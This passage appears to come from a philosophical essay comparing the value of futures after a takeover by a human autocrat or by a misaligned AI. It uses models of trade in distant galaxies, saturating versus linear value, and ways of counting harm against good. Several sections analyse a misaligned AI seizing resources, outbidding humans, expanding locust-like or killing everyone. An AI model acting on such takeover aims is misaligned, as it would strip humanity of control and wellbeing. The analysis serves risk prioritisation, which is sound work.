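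Forethought also suggests a way for a sole ruler to benefit from the choices of many others. Very distant civilisations may contain many minds that make decisions much as the ruler does. If the ruler spends resources on something they would all value, that is evidence that the others will too, even though none of them can communicate. The ruler can't leave the spending to the others, because deciding not to contribute is evidence that they won't either. The argument will persuade only someone who accepts that kind of reasoning about evidence and believes that enough similar minds exist.

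People might also agree on the wrong goal. A nationalist who cares a hundred times as much about the nation as about everyone's flourishing would rather work with a billion compatriots for the nation than with ten billion people worldwide for everyone. Others might unite around punishing wrongdoers harshly. Someone who values resources linearly might prefer that people with such goals had never cooperated.

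### Threats, destroyers and people who think alike

A sole ruler has nobody to threaten, but when several people hold power, they can use threats to take resources from one another. For example, someone indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat billions of them unless an animal lover hands over resources. Such a threat can move resources away from good uses even if nobody carries it out. Decent people may be worse at this sort of bargaining because they make fewer threats themselves.

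Forethought also adds "destroyers" to the model, people who would ruin everything if they could. One might start a wasteful race for space, or trigger a physical catastrophe that spreads at close to the speed of light. If each power-holder is a destroyer with probability *d*, and a single destroyer reduces the value to 0, the expected value becomes:

*p*/(*p* + *q*) × [(1 − *d*)^*N* − (1 − *p* − *q* − *d*)^*N*]

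If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, one in 10,000 is a rival, and one in a million is a destroyer, the expected value peaks at 0.48 with about 26,500 power-holders. With a million power-holders, it falls to 0.18, because there is a 63% chance that at least one is a destroyer. Forethought thinks it fairly unlikely that one person could do so much damage, since others could insist on safeguards before letting anyone leave the solar system.

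Real power-holders also wouldn't be a random sample. People who seize power together may work for the same company or belong to the same political faction. If 10,000 power-holders fall into 100 groups whose members all think alike, they count as 100 people in the model, and the expected value drops from 0.43 to 0.01. This objection is weaker when power lies with a broad class, such as everyone who owns capital.

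Powerful people who disagree may also improve one another's values. A dictator could live among flatterers whose safety depends on agreeing, while people of equal power can argue with each other safely. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from moving from one power-holder to somewhere between ten and a hundred, provided that they talk to one another and don't retreat to their own flattering AIs.

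With these effects combined, Forethought's models put the best number of power-holders somewhere between 10,000 and a million. Its overall guess is higher because the models leave out fairness and the likelihood that the people who seize power are worse than average. The narrower result, that a small group is much worse than a large one, depends on most people being easygoers or on large groups managing to act together.

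Voting could undo the gains from trade. If a majority decides how to use distant galaxies, it could ban something that only a minority values, even though the majority has no use for the galaxies.

### When one of the parties is a misaligned AI

A misaligned AI with insatiable goals would be another rival, and probably a far richer one than any human. It would trade with easygoers for distant galaxies on the same favorable terms that make such trades so useful to bodhisattvas.

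Suppose the AI starts with a share *A* of all resources and a million people hold the rest equally. Bodhisattvas make up a fraction *p* of these people and rivals a fraction *q*, each equal to one in 10,000. Those with insatiable aims get distant galaxies in proportion to their starting resources. The value is *p*(1 − *A*) / [(*p* + *q*)(1 − *A*) + *A*].

| AI's starting share | Value of the future |
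|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.33 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0097 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.0009 |

An AI that started with 1% of the resources would end up with about 98% of the distant galaxies. Humans could prevent this by agreeing not to sell to it. The AI would then keep its 1%, bodhisattvas would get half of the rest, and the value would be 0.495. But easygoers have no reason of their own to care who buys their galaxies, so the ban would need an authority strong enough to enforce it on an AI.

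The AI might not need to trade for anything. *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (Carlsmith, 2025) considers whether good values might be at an inherent disadvantage against "locust-like" ones. An AI that cared only about spreading could put all its resources into expanding quickly, while people who stopped to build good societies would fall behind. It also wouldn't join a deal to fund flourishing civilisations, because it wouldn't value them.

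Trade also matters if a nearly all-powerful ruler lets other people keep something small. Suppose these people own one star system that the ruler wants. An easygoing autocrat who respects their ownership might give them a million distant galaxies for it, since those galaxies are worth nothing to him or her. An AI that wants as much matter as possible would give about one star system.

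## Whether value really levels off

Earlier tables show what follows from each value curve a judge might pick. But there are arguments for and against each curve, including arguments against some curves that look harmless in a table.

### Adding up galaxy by galaxy

The main argument for a linear view is that a galaxy of good lives seems to be worth the same whatever exists elsewhere. Philosophers call this separability. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, define it for populations. For any unaffected group Z, population X is better than population Y if and only if X plus Z is better than Y plus Z.

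A saturating judge can accept this when outcomes are certain, since two good galaxies are better than one whether or not anybody lives elsewhere, but gambles are a problem. Suppose a judge who is half satisfied by one good galaxy must choose between filling one galaxy for certain and a 10% chance of filling a hundred. If the rest of the universe is empty, the certain galaxy scores 0.50 and the gamble 0.099, so the judge should choose the certain galaxy. Now suppose that 1,000 galaxies full of good lives already exist, too far away for anything from Earth to reach. The certain galaxy then adds about 0.000001 to the value of the universe and the gamble adds about 0.000009, so the judge should gamble. The options are the same in both cases, yet the judge can't choose well without knowing about places that nobody here will ever see. A linear judge compares one expected galaxy with ten and gambles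 in both cases.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article on how people who care about the long-term future should set priorities, calls it absurd for ancient societies or alien civilisations to affect what is best to do today. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) raise the same objection with a present-day example. If someone could greatly improve the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people, it would be odd to call the improvement trivial because wonderful things had happened in remote galaxies long ago.

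They also describe a more extreme case, in which a gamble's result depends on what exists elsewhere. Suppose there is an even chance that a million good galaxies exist beyond our reach. One project would fill a billion more galaxies if those distant ones exist and none if they don't. Another has a one-in-100,000 chance of filling a single galaxy, and only if the distant ones don't exist. The saturating judge thinks the second project is about five times as good, because a billion extra galaxies add almost nothing to a universe that already has a million.

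To ignore distant galaxies in every gamble, a judge has to give each galaxy a fixed value and add up the values. If all the galaxies are equally good, total value is proportional to their number. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* concludes that linear views, and only linear views, are separable at large scales. It allows that, at small scales, one region can make another more productive, for instance through trade. Someone who accepts the argument must score an autocrat's future at 0.1 if the autocrat leaves 10% of resources for ends that others value, and an AI's future at 0.000001 if the AI leaves a millionth.

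### Tiny chances of enormous futures

The main argument against a linear view is also about gambles. Forethought compares a guaranteed "common-sense utopia" to a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. In the utopia, a hundred billion happy people live in the solar system at any time. If value is linear and the best future is worth 1, a society limited to one of the 10²² reachable stars is worth at most 10⁻²², while the gamble is worth about 10⁻⁵. Someone who holds the linear view would value the gamble about 10¹⁷ times as highly, and would still prefer it if the chance of a near-best future were one in a billion billion.

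Someone who values resources linearly can still think it wrong to take the gamble. But this doesn't change the ranking, and the comparison between an autocrat's future and an AI's depends only on the ranking.

Beckstead and Thomas explain why the problem is hard to avoid, using a much longer version of the chain of trades described earlier. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life, and the devil repeatedly offers to swap it for a ticket with ten times as many years and 0.999 times the chance of working. Each swap looks like a good deal. After 50,000 swaps, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ more years, and dies that night.

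Anyone who ranks these tickets has to accept one of three things:

- Recklessness: for any certain prize, there is some larger prize that is better even at an arbitrarily tiny chance.
- Timidity: at some point, no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a tiny drop in the chance of getting it.
- Non-transitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

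If the value of a gamble is the chance of winning multiplied by the value of the prize, recklessness means that value has no ceiling and timidity means that it has one. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) uses "fanaticism" to mean much the same as recklessness.

Expected-utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, gives another reason to want a ceiling. The St Petersburg gamble offers a half chance of 2 units of value, a quarter chance of 4, an eighth chance of 8 and so on forever. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite and the gamble is better than any of its possible prizes. Suppose Ann and Ben each hold a ticket for a separate gamble of this kind. Whatever Ben wins, Ann would rather keep her unplayed ticket than take his prize, even though her ticket is no better than his was before he played it. Someone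 whose value function has a ceiling never faces this problem, because the prizes can't keep doubling in value. Beckstead and Thomas show that a similar conflict arises for every reckless ranking, even if it doesn't use expected values.

Nobody could offer this gamble in a universe of 20 billion galaxies. If the prizes were two galaxies, four, eight and so on, the galaxies would run out after 34 doublings, and a linear judge would value the shortened gamble at about 35 galaxies. But no one can be certain that physics allows no more than 20 billion galaxies, or even that it allows only a finite amount of good. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless judge must prefer any chance of an infinite prize, however small, to any certain finite prize. They imagine descendants who are almost sure that infinite value is impossible but devote nearly all their resources to looking for it when they could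 be building a utopia. A linear judge who accepted this would care less about how much of the reachable universe a ruler used well than about the chance that someone under that ruler found a way to create infinite value.

A ceiling on value also leads to strange choices about risk. Suppose ten billion years of happy life are worth nearly as much to someone as any amount of extra life could be. One coin toss gives either those ten billion years or an hour of misery. Another gives either 10⁸⁰ happy years or an hour and one second of misery. The person should prefer the first toss, because the extra second of misery matters more to them than the extra happy years.

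A ceiling on value doesn't stop a judge from favoring long shots either. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that its glorious past was faked. One policy would modestly help everyone alive if the past was as good as it seems. Another would help just a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory were true. If the past really was glorious, the universe is already near the ceiling and nothing done now adds much value. So the judge may prefer the policy that almost certainly helps no one.

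### A ceiling on the value of everything

Anyone who thinks value has a ceiling has to say what the ceiling applies to. The obvious answer is the value of the whole universe, including places humanity will never reach. Forethought argues that this makes a saturating view linear in practice. On leading cosmological theories, the observable universe is a tiny part of the whole, which could be infinite, so many other civilisations probably exist. Humanity can then change the total value by only a very small proportion, and a smooth curve is almost straight over such a small range.

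Suppose that *M* good galaxies exist elsewhere, that *n* galaxies here go to good uses, and that a universe with *x* good galaxies has the value *x*/(*x* + 1). The value added here is

*n* / [(*M* + 1)(*M* + *n* + 1)] = *n*/(*M* + 1)² × [1 − *n*/(*M* + 1) + …]

The part outside the square brackets is proportional to *n*, and the first correction inside them is about *n*/*M*. If *M* is a thousand trillion, the correction is at most 0.002%, even if *n* is 20 billion, the number of reachable galaxies.

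The table shows how the comparison between the rulers changes with the number of good galaxies elsewhere. The scale still runs from 0 for extinction here to 1 for the best feasible future. Every galaxy a ruler leaves goes to good uses.

| Good galaxies elsewhere | Autocrat leaving 10% | AI leaving a millionth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.99995 |
| 1 million | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.70 | 0.00002 |
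| 1 trillion | 0.10 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 trillion | 0.10 | 0.000001 |

In an otherwise empty universe, the two futures are almost equally good. If there were a million good galaxies elsewhere, the autocrat's future would be nearly perfect and the AI's nearly worthless. With a trillion, the scores would match those under linear value. Each ruler leaves the same galaxies to the same people in every row, so the scores differ between rows only because of what exists in places neither ruler can affect.

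Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for many other views that don't simply add up value. One is average utilitarianism, which judges a world by how well off its inhabitants are on average. Suppose ten billion people each have a welfare of 1, and we can either raise all of them to 2 or add new people with a welfare of 1.5. If nobody else exists, an average utilitarian prefers the first option however many people we could add. But if a vastly larger population lives elsewhere with an average welfare of 0, which option gives the higher average depends almost entirely on how much welfare each adds to the total. Adding 7 billion new people is then better than raising everybody, because it adds 10.5 billion units of welfare instead of 10 billion. Tarsney and Thomas think the real background population, which includes past animals and distant aliens, is plausibly much larger than any population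 Earth's descendants could produce.

However, how much the galaxies elsewhere straighten the curve depends on how it approaches its ceiling. A judge might say that a universe with *x* good galaxies has the value 1 − e^(−*x*), so that each galaxy closes the same fraction of the remaining distance to the ceiling. With *M* good galaxies elsewhere, *n* more here add e^(−*M*) × (1 − e^(−*n*)). The galaxies elsewhere multiply the value each option adds by the same tiny number, so they don't affect how the judge ranks options here, and both rulers still score almost exactly 1. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that bounded views may be nearly linear in practice, but its example curve, the hyperbolic tangent, approaches its ceiling in this same way. Its argument works if the curve bends only over amounts much larger than anything humanity could add, or if it flattens as slowly as *x*/(*x* + 1) does.

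An exponential judge, however, is extremely cautious and prefers twenty galaxies for certain to a 99.9999% chance of all 20 billion. The judge also still violates separability when the results of a gamble depend on what exists elsewhere.

### A ceiling on the difference humanity makes

Someone who wants value to level off at a scale humanity can reach can apply the ceiling only to the difference humanity makes and ignore the rest of the universe. This gives the scores in the earlier tables, however many aliens there are. But someone who does this can prefer a prospect that is clearly worse for the universe.

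The next table adapts an example from *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) to galaxies. A fair coin flip determines whether ten good galaxies exist elsewhere, and the table shows the total number of good galaxies in the universe.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 1,000 |

Option A leads to a universe with 10 or 20 good galaxies, and option B to one with 10 or 1,000, each with a probability of one half. For any target number of good galaxies, B is at least as likely as A to reach it, and for targets from 21 to 1,000 it is more likely. B therefore stochastically dominates A, so anybody who cares only about how good the universe is should choose B.

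A judge who looks at the difference each option makes prefers A. Option A adds ten galaxies either way, which scores 10/11, or about 0.91, if one galaxy half satisfies the judge. Option B adds nothing on heads and a thousand galaxies on tails, for an expected score of about 0.50. Raising the thousand to a billion wouldn't help, because an even chance of the maximum score of 1 has an expected score of only 0.5.

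When several people reason like this, they can together produce a worse result however the chances turn out. Suppose Rio and Renzo can each save two lives while doing harm equal to half a life, or take a gamble that saves four lives or none. Exactly one of the two gambles will succeed. If each of them values doing n lives' worth of good at n/(n+1), the safe option scores 0.6 and the gamble 0.4, so both play safe and together do 3 lives' worth of good. If both had gambled, they would certainly have saved four lives. Two distant civilisations could fail in the same way if each capped the value of the difference it makes.

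Greaves and colleagues conclude that caution about the difference one makes can't be pure benevolence, meaning a wish that the world be better. *Better difference-making views* suggests repairs, one of which is to sort each option's possible results from worst to best and compare them in that order, so that it no longer matters which results go with heads and which with tails. In the coin example, doing nothing gives 0 or 10, A gives 10 or 20, and B gives 10 or 1,000. After sorting, A adds 10 and 10 while B adds 10 and 990, so B ranks higher. But under most of the proposed repairs, how two options compare can depend on whether a third is available.

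The flaw has little direct effect on the comparison between rulers. It appears when humanity's achievements are correlated with events elsewhere, and there's no obvious reason why a takeover by an autocrat or an AI would be correlated with events in galaxies beyond our reach. But because of the flaw, a ceiling on the value of the difference humanity makes seems more like a theory of what humans would be satisfied to have done than a theory of what makes the universe better.

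### How low the ceiling would be

If the ceiling does apply to humanity's difference, the comparison depends on how high the ceiling is. MacAskill debated this with other philosophers and researchers in Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum on 17 March 2025.

MacAskill suggested that common sense may favour a ceiling on value. He considered a version of the common-sense utopia that ends with the Sun in about five billion years. Classical utilitarianism ranks this utopia below a one-in-10²² chance of an ideal society around every star, which he considered the theory's most troubling problem. The problem also arises at higher probabilities, since he thought it a mistake to give up the smaller society for a 10% chance of one twenty times the size.

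Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker trained in philosophy, asked whether the objection applied only to gambles or also to certain outcomes. He doubted that value could simply stop growing at, say, 10¹² people, calling that "a really weird thing to have written in the stars", and asked for a view that included a ceiling on value without being too crazy. MacAskill had already said that views with diminishing value are also very problematic and that he had no positive view he was excited about.

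Andreas Mogensen, an Oxford philosopher, questioned whether the shape of the curve mattered much. A curve can level off and still leave room for futures many orders of magnitude better than ours if the ceiling is high enough. MacAskill agreed in principle, but thought that people who accept a ceiling do so because of common-sense intuitions, which imply a very low ceiling by cosmic standards. On his view, a good society in our solar system would already be more than halfway to it. Mogensen replied that the axioms of expected-utility theory also give a reason to accept a ceiling, since they require one when extended in the most natural way to gambles with infinitely many outcomes. MacAskill agreed.

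These two reasons have very different consequences. The axioms require a ceiling on value but don't determine its height, so it could be far above anything that 20 billion galaxies could provide. In that case, value would be almost proportional to resources across everything humanity could reach, and the autocrat's 10% would be worth about 100,000 times the AI's millionth.

The intuitions about gambles do limit the height. The table assumes a judge who uses the saturating function and counts the solar-system society as one star system well used. If that judge refuses the gamble because of its value, each row shows the largest number of star systems that could be needed to reach half the maximum value.

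| Gamble the judge refuses, with extinction if it fails | Star systems that half satisfy the judge |
|---|---|
| 10% chance of a society 20 times as large | fewer than 18 |
| 0.1% chance of any future, however good | fewer than about 1,000 |
| 0.001% chance of the best feasible future | fewer than about 100,000 |

The middle row comes from *Beyond Existential Risk*, which reports that common sense would refuse a 99.9% risk of painless extinction for a better future, however good. But a judge who is half satisfied by a whole galaxy, as in most of the earlier tables, should accept all three gambles. An average galaxy has about 500 billion stars, so that judge values the solar-system society at about 2 × 10⁻¹², much less than a 0.001% chance of the best future. A view can therefore level off within the first galaxy and still face the objection about tiny probabilities that makes people want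 a ceiling on value.

If the ceiling is low enough to avoid the objection, the two rulers' futures have almost the same value. An AI that left a millionth of resources for good uses would leave 10¹⁶ stars. Even if the judge needed 100,000 star systems to be half satisfied, the AI's future would fall short of the ceiling by about one part in 100 billion, and the autocrat's by even less.

There is also a limit on how low the ceiling can be. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that if the world were already close to the ceiling, survival would no longer offer the enormous gains that make people care so much about the long-term future. But a ceiling could be far above the value of everything in history and still be within reach of one solar system. About a hundred billion people have ever been born. If a hundred billion people at a time lived for a century each, over five billion years there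 would be 5 × 10¹⁸ lives, or 50 million times as many.

The intuitions behind a low ceiling may have other explanations. Lukas Gloor, another participant in the symposium, said that the solar-system society appeals to him because it ensures continuity for people who already exist, many of whom have goals that don't need many resources. People who refuse the gambles for that reason are protecting the living and may have no view about whether a second good galaxy is worth less than the first. Barnett's 2024 preference for the safe bet, which he stated from a personal perspective, was ambiguous in the same way. A better test would ask people to choose between gambles that affect only distant galaxies and put nobody now alive at risk.

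David Manheim, also in the symposium, suggested a different reason for a ceiling: a life that exactly repeats another may add little. If so, a limited number of people could realize nearly all possible value. The height of the ceiling would then depend on how many importantly different good lives are possible. Nobody knows that number, and there could be far more such lives than one solar system could hold.

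Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, worried that views on which extra lives count for less lead towards egoism, for a reason similar to the one in the conspiracy theory story. Suppose you think there's a small chance that only you are conscious. If so, the universe contains very little good, and a benefit to you counts for a lot. If billions of others are conscious, a ceiling on total value may make anything you do for them count for almost nothing. The unlikely case can therefore decide what you should do. St Jules thought that capping the difference one makes, rather than total value, might avoid this, although it would bring back the problem with stochastic dominance.

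## When harm is counted separately from good

So far, we have assumed that each galaxy a ruler controls either benefits others or is wasted. But a ruler could also fill a galaxy with prisons for old enemies, or run it with workers who suffer. Anyone comparing these futures has to weigh that harm against the good done elsewhere, and someone with a saturating view can do this in two very different ways.

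### Level off first, or subtract first

One unit of harm is the amount that a linear judge thinks cancels one unit of good. A future contains *g* units of good and *b* units of harm. The saturating curve is *f*(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + *k*), where *k* is the amount at which the curve reaches half its limit.

- Separate counting: *V* = *f*(*g*) − *f*(*b*)
- Joint counting: *V* = *f*(*g* − *b*), where a negative total scores as far below 0 as the same positive total scores above it

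With separate counting, the judge gives the total good and the total harm their own scores, each of which levels off as the total grows, then subtracts the harm score from the good score. With joint counting, the judge subtracts the harm from the good first, then gives the difference a score that levels off in the same way.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the two using a choice between 10 units of good with 1 unit of harm, and 5 units of good with no harm. Here are the scores if one unit half satisfies the judge.

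| Way of counting | 10 good, 1 harm | 5 good, no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9 | 5 |
| Joint | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Separate | 0.41 | 0.83 |

The linear and joint judges both choose the larger amount of good despite the harm. The separate judge refuses the trade because it was already nearly satisfied with 5 units of good, so going to 10 adds only 0.08, while the first unit of harm subtracts 0.50. If *k* rises to 5 units, the two options tie at 0.50, and at higher values of *k* the separate judge also accepts the harm.

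MacAskill and Moorhouse find it more natural to count harm and good separately than together. Separate counting fits the idea that a prisoner's torment is just as bad no matter how many happy people live elsewhere.

### One star in 10²²

Suppose a judge counts good and harm separately, treats them symmetrically, and thinks a good society around a single star has half the maximum possible value. A civilisation fills all 10²² reachable stars with good lives except one, where the lives are as bad as the others are good. One part in 10²² of the world's present wealth, about $400 trillion, is four millionths of a cent. Yet if the maximum value is 1, the good scores almost 1 and the harm around that one star scores 0.5, so the future is worth only about 0.5. The harm would cancel more than half the value if a good society around one star were worth more than half the maximum.

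A judge who needs a whole galaxy to be half satisfied is less sensitive to harm, because it takes a galaxy's worth of harm, one part in 20 billion, to cancel half the value.

The symmetric version is also the lenient one, because it limits how much harm can count, just as it limits how much good can count. A universe with 1,000 star systems of torment and nothing else scores −0.999 when *k* is one star system. Making the torment a billion times larger would lower the score by only another 0.001. Adding a hundredth of a star system of good lives would raise it by 0.0099, so the judge should accept the billionfold increase in torment to get them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that any limit on harm that takes effect at a small enough scale to matter is implausible for this reason.

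Without a floor, every unit of harm counts as much as the first. If the first unit of harm also counts as much as the first unit of good, torment in one star system cancels all the good in the rest of the universe, and torment in two makes the future worse than extinction.

A judge could instead cap harm at, say, a tenth of the ceiling on good. Adding mostly misery to a world can then raise its score. For example, one star system of torment packaged with a hundredth of a star system of good lives scores −0.04, but a thousand such packages together score 0.81, even though they still contain a hundred times as much torment as good.

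### The tipping problem

When the judge counts harm and good together, tiny amounts of harm no longer dominate the comparison. One bad star among 10²² makes no noticeable difference, because the good left after subtracting the harm is still far more than the judge needs.

The trouble appears when good and harm are both enormous. Suppose half of the reachable stars hold good lives and half hold equally bad ones. The total is 0, so the future is no better than extinction. Now turn ten of the bad star systems into good ones. The balance rises to 20 star systems, and with *k* at one star system the score rises to 0.95. Turning ten good systems bad instead would give −0.95. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, good exactly balances a million galaxies of harm, and adding one happy society around one more star raises the future from worthless to mostly great. They find it strange that so small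 a change in the balance could matter so much.

Joint counting gives scores that are just as odd on either side of the tipping point as at it. A universe that is 51% good lives and 49% torment scores practically 1.00, the same as a universe with no torment at all. Anyone who minds the 9.8 billion galaxies of torment has a reason to reject joint counting, even if, as a defender could reply, good and harm will never balance to within the twenty stars in 10²² needed to reach the tipping point.

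Joint counting also handles gambles badly. If harm has a floor, a judge facing a universe full of torment should accept a gamble with even odds of cancelling the torment or making it vastly larger. If harm has no floor, the judge may favour extinction. With *k* at one galaxy, a universe of pure torment scores −20 billion, so a one-in-a-billion chance of it outweighs a near-certain perfect future. Separate counting without a floor has the same consequence. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that the judge could still want humanity to survive if aliens would otherwise settle our part of the universe and might treat it worse.

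### A cruel autocrat and an indifferent AI

Suppose an autocrat leaves 99% of the universe to people who use it well and spends some of the remaining 1% on torment. An AI leaves a millionth of the universe for good uses, turns the rest into paperclips and hurts nobody. The table gives the scores of both futures for a judge who is half satisfied by one galaxy.

| Ruler | Linear | Joint | Separate, with a floor | Separate, no floor |
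|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocrat, no torment | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Autocrat, one galaxy of torment | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Autocrat, 20 million galaxies of torment | 0.989 | 1.00 | 0.00000005 | −20 million |
| Indifferent AI | 0.000001 | 0.99995 | 0.99995 | 0.99995 |

A judge who counts harm separately from good ranks the autocrat below the AI once the torment takes up about 25 million star systems, or one part in 400 trillion of what is within reach. The autocrat's generosity with the other 99% adds little, because the first few thousand galaxies already bring the good close to its maximum. If the judge counts harm and good together, the autocrat stays ahead whatever happens inside the 1%.

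With a floor, the autocrat's future is still better than extinction as long as the good outweighs the harm. Without a floor, more than a galaxy of torment makes it worse than a future in which an AI kills everyone and leaves nothing.

A small amount of harm barely changes the linear judge's score for the autocrat. Turning one good star into a bad one lowers the score by two parts in 10²², one for the good lost and one for the harm done. In the same way, devoting 1% of all resources to harm lowers it by two percentage points. Harm may deserve more weight than an equal amount of good, and MacAskill's rough estimate is 4 to 10 times as much. At a weight of ten, an autocrat who spent that 1% on torment would still score 0.89, nearly 900,000 times the AI's score. The weight would have to reach about 99 before the linear judge preferred the AI.

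That could happen more easily than it sounds, because the weight also has to reflect how much harm a ruler can produce with a given amount of resources. A sadist would look for the most intense torment that matter can support, while the people in the other galaxies might just live pleasantly. If their lives achieved a hundredth of the best possible value per galaxy, their 99% would be worth 0.0099, and 1% spent on the worst possible torment would outweigh it even if good and harm were weighted equally.

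### Do people who seize power enjoy cruelty?

Much of this depends on how many autocrats would want to hurt anyone once they had nothing to gain. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) collects evidence that some would. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims, and Mao took pleasure in watching torture. On Hitler's orders, executioners hanged the men behind the 1944 plot with piano wire and filmed their deaths, and Albert Speer recalled that Hitler had the film shown over and over. Althaus and Baumann place such people at the far end of four overlapping traits: manipulativeness, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They argue that these traits often come with an obsession with power, and that people reluctant to murder and betray are at a disadvantage where politics is violent.

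Their evidence has weaknesses, several of which they point out themselves. Historians look harder for cruelty in rulers who did great harm and may overlook it in the rest. Unstable countries and extreme ideologies could explain much of what the tyrants did. Some people who rose within autocratic systems, including Lee Kuan Yew and Marcus Aurelius, used their power fairly well. Screening wouldn't help much, because contemporaries often misjudge leaders. For example, Churchill said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but that he didn't think he himself was wrong about Stalin.

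*Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* distinguishes sadists, who like inflicting pain, from fanatics, who believe that wrongdoers deserve it. Fanatics may be more worrying, since boredom wouldn't weaken their sense of justice.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people in six countries that tried to measure how many people want others to suffer forever. It counted only people who agreed that we should create hell for evil people if it didn't exist, that their unbearable pain should last forever, and that at least 1% of humanity deserves this. The proportion was 11–14% in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Agreeing with these statements in a survey is very different from acting on them, and some of these people would surely recoil from creating an actual hell. Still, the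 figures make it hard to treat the wish as a rare disorder.

The same work attributes 69% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to those it classifies as fanatics. This is better evidence of who kills during a struggle for power than of what the winner would do afterwards.

A ruler's appetite for cruelty, like the appetite for comfort, may or may not have a limit. A ruler who wants revenge on particular enemies will run out of them at about 80 million people, or 1% of those alive now, unless the ruler makes copies of them. The good society around one star had 100 billion people at any time, so 80 million people in torment equal 0.0008 of a star system, if a tormented life is as bad as a good life is good. Even a judge who is half satisfied by a single star system would then subtract less than a thousandth. If each tormented life outweighed a thousand good ones, the judge would subtract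 0.44. A doctrine that one person in a hundred deserves hell has no such limit. Applied to everyone who ever lives around 10²² stars, it would produce 10²⁰ star systems of torment, and both kinds of judge who count harm separately would prefer the AI.

### Suffering without cruelty

An AI whose goal is to make paperclips has no interest in causing pain for its own sake. Forethought counts this in favour of AI rulers, since sadism and revenge are human motives that developers will try not to reward in AIs. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* likewise argues that the worst futures may come from fanatics with obedient AIs rather than from uncontrolled AIs.

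But an indifferent AI could still cause suffering on a huge scale by accident. It might run its 20 billion galaxies with minds that suffer, either because such minds worked slightly better or because it had no reason to check. If the suffering workers took up only a billionth of its resources, that would be 20 galaxies' worth. A judge who counts harm separately and is half satisfied by one galaxy would then score the AI's future at 0.05 instead of 0.99995. Human rulers could do the same with digital servants, as Forethought points out. A person might be moved by the servants' complaints, but might also choose to ignore them.

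Conflict could also lead to suffering. Where power is divided, both AIs and people could make the threats described earlier, including threats to torment humans. Threatening harm usually gives more leverage for the same resources than threatening to withhold something good, so a failed threat may cause suffering as well as waste. An AI that cares nothing for people would lose nothing it values by carrying out such a threat.

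It is unclear whether AIs would handle threats worse than people. Forethought expects that any AI clever enough to seize power would avoid disastrous mistakes over threats, though a human who took good AI advice could avoid them too. Althaus and Baumann expect malevolent people to threaten more and compromise less. They cite a study in which people with manipulative, narcissistic or psychopathic traits relied more on hard tactics at work, including threats of punishment, but this is weak evidence about how someone who controlled galaxies would behave. Public research on threats is scarce, partly because writing about them might encourage them.

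The likelihood of each kind of harm is so uncertain that a judge has to compare gambles. Suppose harm has a floor, an autocrat leaves 99% of the universe for good uses, and there is some chance that the autocrat also torments people on the scale of many galaxies. The autocrat's expected score is about 1 minus that chance. An AI that has a 25% chance of killing everyone, and otherwise leaves a millionth of the universe for good uses and harms nobody, scores about 0.75. The autocrat therefore scores higher unless the chance of cruelty on that scale is above 25%, and any suffering among the AI's workers would raise that threshold.

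Without a floor, the amount of harm matters far more than its probability. A 1% chance that the autocrat spends a thousandth of the universe on torment amounts to an expected 200,000 galaxies of torment, 10,000 times as bad as the AI's 20 galaxies of suffering workers. The AI would be the worse ruler only if its workers' suffering took up more than one part in 100,000 of the universe, and nobody has a serious estimate of how much it would take up.

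## Comparing the losses when the right view of value is uncertain

People who work on these risks can make a takeover by an autocrat or by a misaligned AI less likely, but they can't choose between the two. The value of reducing either risk depends on the future that would follow if neither takeover happened.

### What it is worth to prevent each takeover

Let *c* be the value of a future without a takeover, *a* the value of the autocrat's future and *b* the value of the AI's, all on the scale from extinction (0) to the best feasible future (1). An autocrat's takeover loses *c* − *a* and an AI's loses *c* − *b*, so the two losses compare as

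relative loss = (*c* − *b*) / (*c* − *a*)

If the relative loss is 2, cutting the chance of an AI takeover by one percentage point is worth as much as cutting the chance of an autocrat's takeover by two.

Suppose value is linear, and the autocrat leaves a tenth of all resources for good uses while the AI leaves a millionth, as in the earlier examples. Then *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 10⁻⁶.

| Value without a takeover (*c*) | Loss from the AI | Loss from the autocrat | Relative loss |
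|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 |
| 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 6 |

The autocrat's future is worth 100,000 times as much as the AI's in every row, but the relative loss never comes close to that. Suppose a drawer holds $50, and one burglar would leave $10 while another would leave a hundredth of a cent. The first would leave 100,000 times as much, but stopping him saves $40 and stopping the second saves about $50. If the drawer held $12, stopping the first would save $2 and stopping the second about $12.

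The exact size of *b* hardly matters. An AI that left a trillionth would give the same table, and one that left a hundredth would lower the relative loss at *c* = 0.5 only from 1.25 to 1.23. With *b* close to 0, the relative loss is about 1/(1 − *a*/*c*), so it depends on how much of the value of a takeover-free future would survive under the autocrat. (If Davidson is right that the AI would be the better ruler, *b* is larger than *a* and the relative loss falls below 1.)

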